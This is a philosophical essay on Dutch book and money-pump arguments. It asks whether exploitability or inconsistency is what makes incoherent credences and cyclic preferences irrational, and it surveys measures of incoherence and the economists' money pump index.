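When Ben uses Hedden's method for bets on or against the horse, he makes exactly the bets that a coherent person with credences 4/7 and 3/7 would make. Pruss suspected that whenever incoherent credences escape Dutch books by this kind of method, some coherent credences would lead to all the same decisions. He later learned that the idea goes back to de Finetti. Ben's credences may just be 4/7 and 3/7 on an unusual scale, since, as Wroński and Godziszewski point out, using 1 for certainty rather than 2 is only a convention. But Ben also has credence 1 in "the horse will win or it won't", which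 should be 1.4 on the same scale. So either he has made a mistake about the scale, or he has conflicting beliefs that his bets on the horse don't reveal. When he uses Pruss's later method, his bets match no single probability function, so his incoherent credences do affect his decisions.

The resolute academic refuses C at the end of the upfront pump, just as someone who preferred A to C would. If adopting the plan changed their preference, they are safe because their preferences are no longer cyclic. If it didn't, they might still swap A for C when the dean makes a single offer, and the cycle would still show in their behaviour outside the plan. But they would then avoid exploitation only by acting against one of their preferences whenever the cycle would cost them money, which does little to vindicate those preferences.

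When someone's preferences have gaps, the policy doesn't have to overrule any preference. Someone who follows it might choose just like a person who slightly prefers apples in one series of offers, and like a person who slightly prefers oranges in another. Their gap still affects what they do, because given a fresh choice between the apple minus a cent and the orange, they might take either, whereas someone indifferent between the two fruits would take the orange.

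The effect depends on when a series of choices ends. If people forget their refusals each evening, the gap in their preferences returns every morning. If they remember everything they have turned down, each choice restricts later ones, and their behaviour may gradually come to look as if they had complete preferences. Petersen discusses a worry of this kind under the name "trammelling". After once turning down the orange, such a person might never again choose the orange minus a cent. But their own choices would have led them there, and with a different first choice they might have ended up favouring the other fruit.

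## Is exploitability the fault itself or a sign of inconsistency?

An academic who resolutely sticks to a plan avoids losing a dollar to the dean, but may prefer contract A to B, B to C, and C to A all the same. If those preferences are still irrational, losing money can't be the reason. People who hold the inconsistency view say the same about Dutch books, where they think the loss only makes an existing conflict easier to see.

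### Two prices for one thing

In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey first set out rules for preferences between gambles, including transitivity, and used such preferences to define degrees of belief. He then argued that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would also break the rules for preferences. He wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", which he called absurd. He added only in the next sentence that a cunning bettor could make a book against them.

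Ann is an example of what he had in mind. She will pay $1.02 for her two bets on the weather, which together guarantee her $1, but she won't pay more than $1 for a guaranteed dollar.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms thought Ramsey's Dutch book illustrated a fault that was already there. On his reading, the laws of probability are conditions for "the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) quotes a passage in which David Lewis put it more bluntly. Lewis wrote that there aren't many sneaky Dutchmen around, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business. But people who are open to a Dutch book have "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", which he considered irrational even if it isn't risky.

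Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different values at the same time, when both guide one's choices. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling the person the thing at the higher price and buying it back at the lower one. Armendt doesn't think the rule against a divided mind needs these losses to justify it. If an eccentric offered Ann a fortune to keep her credences, she might be wise to accept, but her credences would still be flawed.

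A divided mind only partly explains what is wrong with violating the third axiom, because the Dutch book for that axiom assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. The earlier bettor's prices were $0.30 for horse A, $0.40 for horse B, and $0.60 for "A or B". Consistency requires them to value the first two bets together at $0.60 too, because the pair has the same payoffs as the third bet. But they can do that and still value the bets at $0.30 and $0.40 when each is offered alone. They would then violate the third axiom without valuing anything in two ways.

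Armendt replies by asking why the bets would be worth less together. The most likely reason is that losing both would hurt more than the two separate losses combined. But then the bettor should also be warier of a bet on a single horse when the bookmaker doubles the stake. The price they would pay per dollar of stake would change with the size of the bet, so it would no longer measure how strongly they believe that the horse will win. Armendt concludes that the objection is mostly to the Dutch book argument's starting assumption that people have a single strength of belief whatever is at stake. He grants that his reply doesn't cover pairs of bets that are worth more than their parts. For example, someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones covering the same risks.

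The first axiom is harder to explain this way. Someone who pays $1.10 for a bet that returns at most $1 has made a mistake, but it isn't obvious what they have valued twice. Armendt compares paying more than $1 to paying an unreliable arsonist instead of an insurer. He says that exposure to a loss with no prospect of gain isn't worth paying for. He admits that this may be more than a principle of consistency, and it seems very close to the view that exploitability is itself the fault.

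### Taking the money out of the argument

In Ramsey's version, the conflict is among people's preferences. This makes sense if degrees of belief are a kind of preference, as his and de Finetti's definitions imply. Christensen (1996) thinks they aren't, in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*. The probability axioms are worth discussing only because people can break them, for example by being more confident of rain than of "rain or snow". If someone can hold a belief without the other beliefs that ought to go with it, Christensen argues, they can surely hold it without the preferences that ought to go with it.

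Christensen also imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. Suppose one of them is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow". The agent seems to have made a mistake, even though nobody could sell it a losing bet and it has no preferences that could conflict. Christensen finds it a strain to explain this present mistake by the conflicting preferences that the agent's credences would produce if it ever came to want something.

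Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to describe the mistake in terms of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they took a credence of 0.51 in rain to mean regarding $0.51 as the fair price for a $1 bet on rain. The Dutch book theorem shows that prices that violate the probability axioms can't all be fair, because some set of bets at those prices is certain to lose. Ann would then be wrong in much the same way as someone whose beliefs can't all be true.

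But people can have a credence without thinking the matching price is fair. Someone who can't tell whether a formula is a logical truth or falsehood may have credence 0.5 in it, but they know that the fair price for a bet on it is either $0 or $1. Other people have degrees of belief but no concept of a fair bet. Howson and Urbach hoped to use a basic notion of advantage to explain fairness without mentioning preferences, but Patrick Maher argued in 1997 that this fails.

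Christensen makes a weaker claim, that a credence "sanctions" certain bets as fair. Someone with credence 2/3 in a claim is justified, other things being equal, in judging a bet on it at two to one to be fair. They may still have good reasons not to place the bet, such as a dislike of risk. If a person's credences sanction a set of bets that we can tell is certain to lose without looking at the world, then something is wrong with the credences themselves. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the axioms, not as a proof.

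This argument also assumes that bets that are fair separately are fair together, so in 2004 Christensen restricted it to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent credences are defective in simple agents, the same credences must be defective in everyone.

Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books, objects that even a simple agent's credences sanction bets only in combination with the agent's desire for money. A Dutch book therefore reveals a fault in the combination, and the same credences might be fine in someone with other desires. Hedden's way of valuing bets raises a similar doubt, because an incoherent person who uses it may not regard the bets in a Dutch book as fair.

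In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce concludes that the Dutch book argument's practical character makes it unsuitable for justifying the axioms as rules for belief. Vineberg seems right that nobody has managed to remove preferences from the argument completely. But Christensen's agents without preferences still seem mistaken, so the argument may be a poor guide to what is wrong with them.

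### A cycle with nobody to exploit it

The exploiter is easier to remove from the case against cyclic preferences. Davidson and colleagues had already argued that Mr. S. can't make a rational choice among the three contracts, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. In 2013, Gustafsson argued that this makes the money pump unnecessary. If Mr. S. chooses once from all three contracts, nobody can exploit him, but his preferences still prevent him from making a choice he is satisfied with. On this account, the fact that he can be exploited is only a symptom of the fault in his preferences.

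Levy rejects the argument. He thinks that people's preferences between each pair of three options needn't determine what they prefer when all three are available. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, describes a princess who will have to choose between two princes, and who decides to take whichever would be more likely to win a boxing match. Prince A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A, so her preferences are cyclic. If all three turned up, her rule for pairs wouldn't settle her choice, and she could draw lots without feeling that she had passed over a better husband.

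Gustafsson had replied to a similar objection that it doesn't matter which of the three options Mr. S. would choose, since he would prefer another one to it. Levy answers that this uses preferences between pairs to judge a choice among three, and whether they can be used that way is what is in dispute. Someone might regard contract C as the same whether the alternative is A or B, but regard it differently when both are available.

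This defence works better for the princess than for the academic. The princess's criterion compares two fighters, so it has no clear meaning for three. The academic weighs rank against pay, and each contract's rank and pay stay the same however many others are available. The academic would therefore have to explain why a third contract should change how the other two compare.

Rabinowicz distinguishes benign cycles, in which at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, from vicious cycles, in which none is. But his money pump with repeated offers works even on people with benign cycles. A person may find an option worth choosing when offered all three at once, and still pay a trader to end up with what they started with. If Levy is right, some people with cyclic preferences are exploitable even though their choice from all three options reveals nothing wrong with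 those preferences.

Supporters of the inconsistency view must also explain what makes cyclic preferences inconsistent. Edward reports that Savage said finding cyclic preferences in himself caused him much the same discomfort as finding contradictory beliefs. But contradictory beliefs conflict because they can't all be true. If preferences are judgements about what is better, and "better than" is transitive, then cyclic preferences can't all be true either. If preferences are only dispositions to rank options, as Gustafsson understands them, supporters need another explanation of the conflict.

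### Judging attitudes by what they lead to

Rabinowicz explains the reasoning behind the exploitability view, though he doesn't share it. If the ultimate function of beliefs and preferences is to determine how people act, we can judge them by the actions they lead to, and any that can make someone act in an obviously self-defeating way must be irrational. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) compares arguments of this kind to knowing a corrupt tree by its fruit.

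This gives people a reason to care about the axioms. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005) and later papers, the philosopher Niko Kolodny questioned whether anyone has a reason to keep their attitudes formally consistent for its own sake. If Ann never bets, and the extra two hundredths in her credences never affect a decision, it is hard to say what she would gain by correcting them. Kolodny suggests that conflicts between attitudes matter because they guarantee that at least one of the attitudes lacks good support. No weather forecast could justify both of Ann's credences, so her real mistake is to hold whichever one her evidence doesn't support.

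Kolodny's suggestion is less helpful with preferences. Under standard decision theory, people may want nearly anything, so there may be no reason against any one of the academic's three preferences. Rabinowicz even thinks cyclic preferences could be well grounded, since the options differ in several respects and people compare them in pairs. If each preference is fine by itself, a supporter of the inconsistency view must explain why the academic should give one up. Armendt says it is hard to find any principle more fundamental than the one against a divided mind. Even if he is right, this won't persuade someone who doubts the principle. A supporter of the exploitability view can at least point to the lost dollar.

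Rabinowicz's own objection to the exploitability view is that we should also judge attitudes by the grounds people have for them. Suppose someone expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical about some claim. They have good grounds for distrusting their future credence, but a bookmaker can exploit this distrust, just as one exploited Delia, who thought she might get drunk and overestimate how healthy kebabs are.

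Foresight doesn't always help such people. Delia could stop the original scheme by refusing the first two bets. But suppose the bookmaker gives her a penny for each bet she accepts, and will offer the third bet at 10pm whatever she does, as long as her credence has risen by then. While sober, she knows that her drunk self will accept the third bet whether or not she accepts the others. The first two bets are fair by her present credences, and the penny makes each worth taking, so she accepts them. She ends up one or two pence poorer, a loss she could foresee.

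Rabinowicz argues that if exploitability doesn't prove that Delia is irrational, it may not prove that the academic is irrational either. He compares a person at different times to a married couple who share their money but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. A trader charges the wife to swap A for B, then the husband to swap B for C, and then the wife to swap C for A. The couple have paid three times to end up with A again, although neither has cyclic preferences.

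Rabinowicz acknowledges that one could object to the comparison. Delia expects her judgement to get worse, while the academic expects to have the same preferences throughout. This difference seems important, but it has nothing to do with how much either of them loses. The academic's preferences all belong to one person at one time, so it is natural to expect them to be consistent with one another.

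### Losses that may never happen

A car whose brakes fail in heavy rain is defective even in a dry summer, because it will probably rain sooner or later. If the brakes failed only at −150°C, nobody would bother to fix them. Exploitability looks more like the second kind of fault, because few people with inconsistent preferences will ever meet someone who tries to exploit them.

*Money-Pump Arguments* by Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if there is even one possible situation in which they would force an irrational choice. He calls this the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. He bases it on the idea that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on which offers they happen to receive. Two academics with the same cyclic preferences are therefore equally irrational, even if only one has a dean who schemes to exploit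 those preferences.

The principle doesn't rule out preferences merely because they could cost someone money. If an eccentric fined everyone with transitive preferences, paying the fine wouldn't be an irrational choice, whereas paying the dean is, according to Gustafsson.

But this principle gives up most of the argument's practical basis. An academic who is certain never to meet such a dean, and whose preferences never cost them a cent, is just as irrational under it as one who loses a fortune. The preferences are at fault because they can't be combined with rational choice in every possible situation, which is itself a sort of inconsistency between a set of preferences and a rule for choosing. The possible loss explains why the choice would be irrational, even if nobody ever suffers it.

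Someone who wanted to keep the argument practical could accept rational luck, the idea that how rational a person is can depend on luck. After all, it often makes sense to rely on a habit that fails only in contrived situations. Cyclic preferences would then be irrational only to the extent that someone was likely to exploit them. The orthodox view, as Rabinowicz states it, doesn't include the further claim that a conflict is harmless if nobody can exploit it. It leaves open whether cyclic preferences could be irrational for other reasons.

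### False beliefs and unproven theorems

People lose far more money through false beliefs than through Dutch books. An investor who believes a failing company is sound may lose all their savings, but the loss doesn't show that the belief was irrational. The investor might have read the accounts carefully and been deceived by a clever fraud.

The investor and Ann seem to differ in what someone would need to know to exploit them. To profit from the investor, someone would have to know more about the company than the investor does. In a Dutch book or a money pump, Rabinowicz writes in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, the clever bookie "doesn't know more than the agent herself". Ann's bookmaker needs only her prices and some arithmetic. Christensen infers that Ann's fault is not a failure to match the world, since one can diagnose it without knowing anything about the weather.

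A supporter of the exploitability view can accept all this. If Ann's credences lead to a loss whatever the weather does, they could not have been a good guide to these bets, whereas the investor's belief would have been a good guide if the company had been sound. But this explanation depends on how Ann's credences are related to one another, not on how much she loses. She is irrational even though she loses only two cents, while the investor may be perfectly rational despite going bankrupt.

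A person who has credence 0.5 in Fermat's Last Theorem because they have never heard of a proof is a hard case for both views. Vineberg points out that this person needn't have two different opinions about anything, even if the second axiom makes them incoherent. One could reply that a bet which pays $1 if the theorem is true is the same as a gift of $1, and that the doubter values the first at $0.50 and the second at $1. If two things are the same whenever they pay the same in every possible case, the doubter has a divided mind and no way of telling. If they are the same only when a person can see that they are, the doubter is consistent, but so is a bettor who pays $1.02 for Ann's two bets without noticing that together they pay exactly $1. Supporters of the exploitability view have a similar problem in deciding what a bookmaker is allowed to know.

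The doubter's fault, if there is one, seems mild. Vineberg argues in *Coherence and Epistemic Rationality* that incoherence doesn't necessarily involve fallacious reasoning, and the doubter may not have reasoned about the theorem at all. In her encyclopedia entry, she adds that trying to remove every inconsistency of this kind would be hopeless and counterproductive for most people. Having no opinion would avoid some of them, but it doesn't seem more rational than following incomplete evidence.

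Alex Worsnip's account of coherence in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) helps to distinguish Ann from the doubter. According to Worsnip, attitudes are incoherent if, by their nature, people who are fully aware of having them all are disposed to give up at least one. If Ann thinks about her two credences of 0.51 together, she will presumably want to lower one of them. The doubter can be fully aware of having credence 0.5 in the theorem without feeling pressure to change it, because they lack a proof.

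This test's implications for cyclic preferences are less clear. Savage's discomfort suggests that he would have revised his. But the princess might look over the boxing records, see that her preferences are cyclic, and be content to keep them.

### Worse off by one's own standards

Perhaps being exploitable is itself an inconsistency. Ann wants money, but she approves of each bet in a set that is certain to lose her money overall. On this middle position, her attitudes are inconsistent because they recommend steps that together leave her worse off by her own standards. The loss is more than evidence of some further conflict in her beliefs, and the inconsistency exists even if she never meets a bookmaker.

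Vineberg defends something like this, and thinks it is close to what Ramsey meant. Incoherent credences, together with the usual way of valuing bets, form what she calls a self-defeating system of evaluation. On her view, the fault is in how Ann evaluates the bets, so it remains even if she refuses to bet, or if a generous bookmaker reverses the bets and gives her a sure gain. But only people who use their credences to value bets in the usual way have this fault, and Vineberg sees little to show that rationality requires valuing bets that way. The middle position therefore doesn't apply to Christensen's agents who want nothing.

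It partly answers Kolodny, since Ann's own desire for money gives her a reason to care about the conflict. It also explains why the investor is different. The investor wants money and buys shares that will lose money, but nothing in their attitudes guarantees the loss.

Some people are exploitable without having conflicting attitudes at any one time, and others have conflicting attitudes without being exploitable.

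| Person | Exploitable? | Conflicting attitudes at one time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, with credence 0.51 in both rain and no rain | Yes | Yes |
| Delia, who thinks she may get drunk and misjudge kebabs | Yes | No |
| A bettor who pays at most $0.20 for a bet on each of two horses and at most $0.30 for a bet on either winning | No | Yes |
| A record collector with cyclic preferences too slight to pay for | No | Yes, if a cycle is a conflict |

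The middle position applies most clearly to Ann. Delia ends up worse off by her own standards, but those standards change during the evening. Lewis thought that a Dutch book spread over time also reveals contradictory opinions, which would make Delia irrational. Other philosophers reply that a person's beliefs at different times needn't be consistent with each other. Mahtani excludes Delia's bets because they wouldn't lose money under every interpretation of the sentences involved.

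Fred, the science student whose credence in his hypothesis will jump to 0.9 if his experiment goes well, could resemble either Ann or Delia. Skyrms and Armendt both defend Conditionalization by considering people already committed to some way of revising their beliefs. If Fred now plans to jump to 0.9, his plan conflicts with his present credence of 0.7 in the hypothesis given that the experiment succeeds, so he is both inconsistent and exploitable. If he only predicts that he will get overexcited, he is more like Delia.

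The bettor with two horses has as divided a mind as Ann. Nobody can guarantee a profit from this, but a bettor who buys the two separate bets for $0.40 when the single bet costs $0.35 does worse by their own standards than they could. A supporter of the middle position could call this a practical inconsistency by comparing what people get with everything they could have had, instead of with what they would have had by refusing every offer. But people who simply prefer more money to less also fail this broader test if the offers never end.

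The record collector loses nothing on either comparison. If their cyclic preferences are irrational, the reason can't be practical, even in the broadest sense. The reason would have to be that when red, blue and green sleeves are all available at the same price, the collector prefers another sleeve to whichever one they choose. Levy would say that even this doesn't follow from preferences between pairs.

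## Does a smaller violation mean a smaller possible loss?

Hardly anyone's credences obey the axioms perfectly. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) lists some ways psychologists have found people breaking them, such as being more confident that two things are both true than that one of them is. For people who can't become fully coherent, avoiding exploitation is a reason to become more coherent only if doing so reduces what a bookmaker could take from them.

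### Taking the stakes out of the loss

Suppose Greg has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.7 that it won't. If he buys a $1 bet on each, he pays $1.40, gets back $1 and loses 40 cents. Ann, whose credences are both 0.51, loses two cents on the same bets. But a bookmaker can take $20 from either of them, by selling Greg two $50 bets or Ann two $1,000 bets. The raw loss depends on how much the bookmaker bets, so we can't use it to determine which of them is more incoherent.

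In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divided the sure loss by the amount one side has to put up, which is the sum of the most that side could lose on each bet. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they also considered dividing the sure loss by the stakes, where a stake is what a bet pays if it wins.

| Sure loss divided by | Ann (0.51 and 0.51) | Greg (0.7 and 0.7) |
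|---|---|---|
| The largest stake | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| The total stakes | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| The total the bettor puts up | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| The total the bookmaker puts up | 0.02 | 0.67 |

These figures assume that the bookmaker chooses the stakes that make the ratio as large as possible. Against Greg, those are equal stakes. With stakes of $1 on rain and $0.80 on no rain, Greg would be certain to lose only 26 cents, or 14% of the total stakes instead of 20%.

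All four measures rank Greg as more incoherent than Ann, but some of them can fail to reflect a reduction in incoherence. Suppose someone pays $1.50 for a bet that is certain to return $1, and later lowers their price to $1.10. The amount they put up, meaning the most they can lose, falls from 50 cents to 10 cents, but they are certain to lose all of it at either price. The loss divided by what they put up therefore stays at 1 until their price reaches exactly $1, when it drops to 0. Dividing by what the bookmaker puts up is no better, because the bookmaker can't lose this bet and so puts up nothing. Only dividing by the stake reflects the improvement, giving 0.50 and then 0.10.

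Schervish and colleagues also measured the incoherence of always choosing a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis, however noisy the data, as some statisticians do. Suppose the hypothesis is that some quantity is 0, the only alternative is that it is 1, and the statistician will measure it once. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the 5% test is the best choice for someone with credence 0.76 in the hypothesis. If the standard deviation is 2, it is the best choice for someone with credence 0.67. If we treat preferring one test to another as a willingness to trade them, the statistician has two prices for a bet that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true. Buying the bet for $0.76 and selling it for $0.67 loses nine cents for certain, which is about 8% of the $1.09 the statistician puts up ($0.76 to buy and $0.33 at risk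 in the sale).

### Distance from coherent credences

Greg could become coherent by lowering both credences to 0.5 or just one to 0.3. Either way, his corrections add up to 0.40, and $0.40 is also the most he can lose when no stake is above $1. His largest correction is smallest when he lowers both credences by 0.20, which equals his loss as a share of the total stakes. The same is true of Ann, whose corrections add up to 0.02 and need be no larger than 0.01 each.

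De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that these quantities match for any finite set of credences. Half of the result follows from the converse of the Dutch book theorem, which implies that someone betting at the nearest coherent prices would break even or better in at least one outcome. Betting at their actual prices costs them, on each bet, at most the stake times the correction to that price. Their sure loss therefore can't exceed the sum of the corrections if no stake is above $1, or the largest correction if the stakes add up to $1.

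The result also shows that a bookmaker can always find stakes that reach these limits. This follows from duality in linear programming, by which the size of the smallest correction equals the largest loss.

The bettor with prices of $0.30 for horse A, $0.40 for horse B and $0.60 for "A or B" loses ten cents on three $1 bets. Raising the last price by ten cents would make the prices coherent. The bettor could also keep each correction small by lowering the first two prices and raising the last, each by three and a third cents, which is the loss divided by the total stakes of $3.

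The result also covers people with separate buying and selling prices, but for them the distance is measured to prices that fit at least one probability function. Someone who will pay at most $0.20 for a bet on each of two horses, and at most $0.30 for a bet on either winning, already has such prices. Both measures are therefore zero for this person, even though the prices conflict.

The choice of measure matters when someone has more than one conflict. Suppose Greg also has credence 0.51 that a horse will win a race and 0.51 that it won't. If he corrects the horse credences, his loss as a share of the total stakes stays at 0.20, because a bookmaker seeking the highest ratio would have bet with him only about the rain. But with each stake capped at $1, the most he can lose falls from 42 cents to 40 cents.

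The philosopher Julia Staffel prefers to limit each stake separately. In her original version, every stake was either the full amount or nothing. De Bona and Finger found that some incoherent people can't be given bets that guarantee a loss under this restriction, so they allowed any stake up to the limit.

Correcting an obvious conflict may do little to reduce the possible loss. Suppose someone has credence 0.51 in "rain with wind", 0.50 in "rain without wind" and 0.80 in rain. The first two conflict because they add up to more than 1, though each is compatible with the third. Lowering the 0.51 to 0.50 removes this conflict, but the two credences now require credence 1 in rain, not 0.80. With $1 bets, a bookmaker can still take 20 cents from this person, down from 21. Someone trying to approximate coherence therefore has to consider all their credences together. De Bona and Finger note that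 even checking whether a set of credences is coherent is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Accuracy and good decisions

Reducing one's exposure to Dutch books would be more worthwhile if it also made one's credences more accurate. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses Staffel's argument that it can. Staffel relies on results she proved with Glauber De Bona, which show that people with incoherent credences can always move towards coherence in a way that reduces their exposure and is certain to make their credences more accurate.

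A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. The Brier score adds up the squared errors, so lower scores are better. Greg's score is 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58, whether or not it rains. If he lowers both credences to 0.6, his score falls to 0.52, and if he lowers both to 0.5, it falls to 0.50. The most he can lose on $1 bets also falls, from 40 cents to 20 cents and then to zero.

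Other ways of becoming coherent don't guarantee greater accuracy. If Greg keeps his credence of 0.7 in rain and lowers his credence in no rain to 0.3, nobody can make a Dutch book against him. But if it stays dry, his score will be 0.98, much worse than with his old credences.

People who are less exposed to sure loss also aren't always more accurate. Someone with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain faces a sure loss of only ten cents on $1 bets, but if it doesn't rain, their Brier score is 1.45. De Bona and Staffel's result gives an incoherent person a good way to improve, but it doesn't justify ranking different people by how much a bookmaker could take from them.

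Konek argues that exposure is also a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In his example, taken from earlier work by other philosophers, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has credence 0.2 in heads, but also 0.2 in tails. He must choose between two options whose values depend on how the coin lands.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

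Given the coin's real chances, G has an expected value of 4.6 and F has 3.8. If Joshua relies on his credence in heads, he will assign the remaining 0.8 to tails and choose G. If he relies on his credence in tails instead, he will assign the remaining 0.8 to heads and choose F.

The nearest coherent credences, by the distance measure that goes with the Brier score, are 0.5 and 0.5. If Joshua moves towards them, he will do worse. Once his credence in heads passes 1/3, it will recommend F, while his credence in tails would have to pass 2/3 to recommend G. At 0.5 and 0.5, both credences recommend F, the worse option. If he instead keeps his credence in heads and raises his credence in tails to 0.8, both will recommend G. An equivalent change in either direction would reduce his exposure by the same amount, so he can't use exposure to choose a direction.

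Konek shows that in any choice between two options that depend on this coin, not just the one between F and G, moving towards the real chances never lowers the expected value of Joshua's decisions, but moving towards 0.5 sometimes does. He therefore proposes to measure the practical value of credences with scoring rules like the Brier score, which other philosophers have shown to be reasonable measures of how well credences guide decisions. He argues that if the scoring rules for accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some path towards coherence is certain to improve both.

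Becoming more coherent reduces Joshua's possible loss on both paths, but his case shows that this reduction may be worth less than what he gives up to get it. Staffel suggests moving to the nearest coherent credences only for people who have no other information about which credence to change, whereas Joshua has the best information he could want.

### Learning something new

Conditionalization, the rule for updating credences on new evidence, is hard to apply to someone whose credences are incoherent to begin with. In an example from De Bona and Staffel, which we can fill in with a cricket match, Jane and Clara both have the following credences:

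- 0.4 that it will rain and the match will be cancelled
- 0.4 that it will rain and the match will go ahead
- 0.9 that it will rain
- 0.1 that it won't rain

We would normally calculate Jane and Clara's credence in a cancellation given rain by dividing their credence in rain and a cancellation (0.4) by their credence in rain (0.9), which gives 0.44. But the same method also gives 0.44 for the match going ahead, and the two should add up to 1. If it rains, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 that the match will be cancelled and 0.5 that it won't, while Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7. Both will then be coherent about the match, but Jane's plan seems to fit her present credences better.

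De Bona and Staffel attribute the difference to how much each plan adds to the possible loss. Jane and Clara can both already lose ten cents on $1 bets, because they value bets on the two ways it could rain at $0.80 in total and a bet on rain itself at $0.90. Jane's plan adds nothing to this loss, but a bookmaker who knows Clara's plan can take 36 cents from her with no stake above $1. Before the weather is known, the bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on "rain and cancelled" for $0.40, buys a $1 bet on "rain and played" from her for $0.40, and sells her a bet that pays $0.40 if it rains for $0.36.

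If it stays dry, Clara has lost the $0.36 she paid for the last bet. If it rains, she collects $0.40 on that bet. The bookmaker then buys a $1 bet on a cancellation from her for $0.30, and sells her a $1 bet on the match going ahead for $0.70. Whether or not the match goes ahead, she collects $1 on one bet and owes $1 on another, so she has also lost $0.36 overall.

De Bona and Staffel propose that people plan their future credences so that the plan adds as little as possible to their incoherence, a rule they call tolerant conditionalization. For people who are already coherent, it is the same as ordinary conditionalization. They intend it as a standard for judging changes of belief, not as a procedure to follow.

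Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* gives an example in which two people each have credences about a coin's bias that don't add up to 1, though the first person's are closer to coherence. They toss the coin once. Each then multiplies their credence in every possible bias by the probability of the result given that bias, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, but doesn't rescale the new credences to add up to 1. If the coin lands heads, the first person remains the more coherent of the two, but if it lands tails, the second person becomes more coherent than the first.

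Both people responded to the evidence in the same way, so Babic concludes that degrees of coherence depend too much on luck to be a fair measure of how rational someone is. His result depends on leaving out the rescaling step, which would make both people coherent after a single toss. He omits it deliberately, to preserve the incoherence he wants to follow. That seems a strange policy for someone trying to become more coherent, and De Bona and Staffel describe their own approach as the opposite. Babic directs his criticism at the argument from accuracy and calls the Dutch book argument "compelling". But his example shows that people who reduce their incoherence may later lose the benefit through an unlucky observation, unless they also choose a suitable way of updating.

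### How much a shopper could lose

To measure how exploitable someone's preferences are, we need to know how much they would pay for what they prefer. In 2011, the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index, which estimates this from ordinary purchases.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper buys two apples and four pears for $10. The next week, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper buys four apples and two pears, also for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. The shopper therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other, having paid $2 extra for it. A trader who charged them $2 to exchange the second basket for the first, and another $2 to exchange it back, would make $4. Dividing this by the $20 the shopper spent gives an index of 20%.

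Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives the general formula. Let p₁ be the prices when the shopper buys basket x₁, and so on, and let p₁·x₂ be what the second basket would have cost at the first prices. For a cycle of *m* purchases, the index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ]

The formula applies only if the shopper could always have afforded the next basket in the cycle, and at least one of those baskets would have been cheaper than the one they bought. Economists call such a cycle a violation of the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Because the formula divides by spending, a household that buys twice as much of everything has the same index. Dividing a Dutch book loss by the stakes removes the effect of scale in the same way.

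One household's purchases may contain many cycles. In Kader's example, three purchases contain three cycles, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%. Echenique and colleagues recommended taking the mean, which is about 19%, or the median. But 25 purchases have more than a trillion possible cycles of ten purchases alone, and computing the exact mean is NP-hard. Echenique and colleagues considered only short cycles when they applied the index to supermarket scanner data. Kader estimated the mean and median for the 396 households in these data that violated the axiom, using random samples of cycles of every length. The results were close to those from cycles of up to four purchases, so ignoring the longer cycles seems to have made little difference.

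A lower average doesn't always mean fewer violations. If a shopper with 25%, 20% and 12.5% cycles eliminated the 12.5% cycle, their mean would rise to 22.5%. Someone who stopped making their mildest mistake could therefore appear more exploitable. The largest index of any cycle avoids this problem, but it doesn't change when someone corrects a milder mistake. The loss as a share of the total stakes has the same limitation.

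The amount also depends on what counts as a violation. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes a total money pump index based on a stricter condition, cyclical monotonicity, which requires the extra amounts around a cycle to total zero or less, even if some of the baskets were unaffordable at the time. A shopper can satisfy the generalized axiom and still violate this condition, so a trader's theoretical profit doesn't always come from intransitive preferences.

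### Exploitable "only to the extent"

In *Money pumping* (2009), Stuart Armstrong claims that people are vulnerable to money pumps "only to the extent" that they depart from the axioms of expected utility theory. Unlike the result for credences, his theorems establish only whether someone is vulnerable, not how the degree of vulnerability depends on the size of the departure.

The first theorem is about what he calls a strong money pump, which returns both sides to where they started, apart from the money. He shows that people who have complete preferences, and who accept every trade that doesn't go against those preferences, are immune to strong pumps if and only if their preferences are transitive. The proof is short because a series of such trades that leads back to the start, with at least one strict improvement on the way, is a violation of transitivity.

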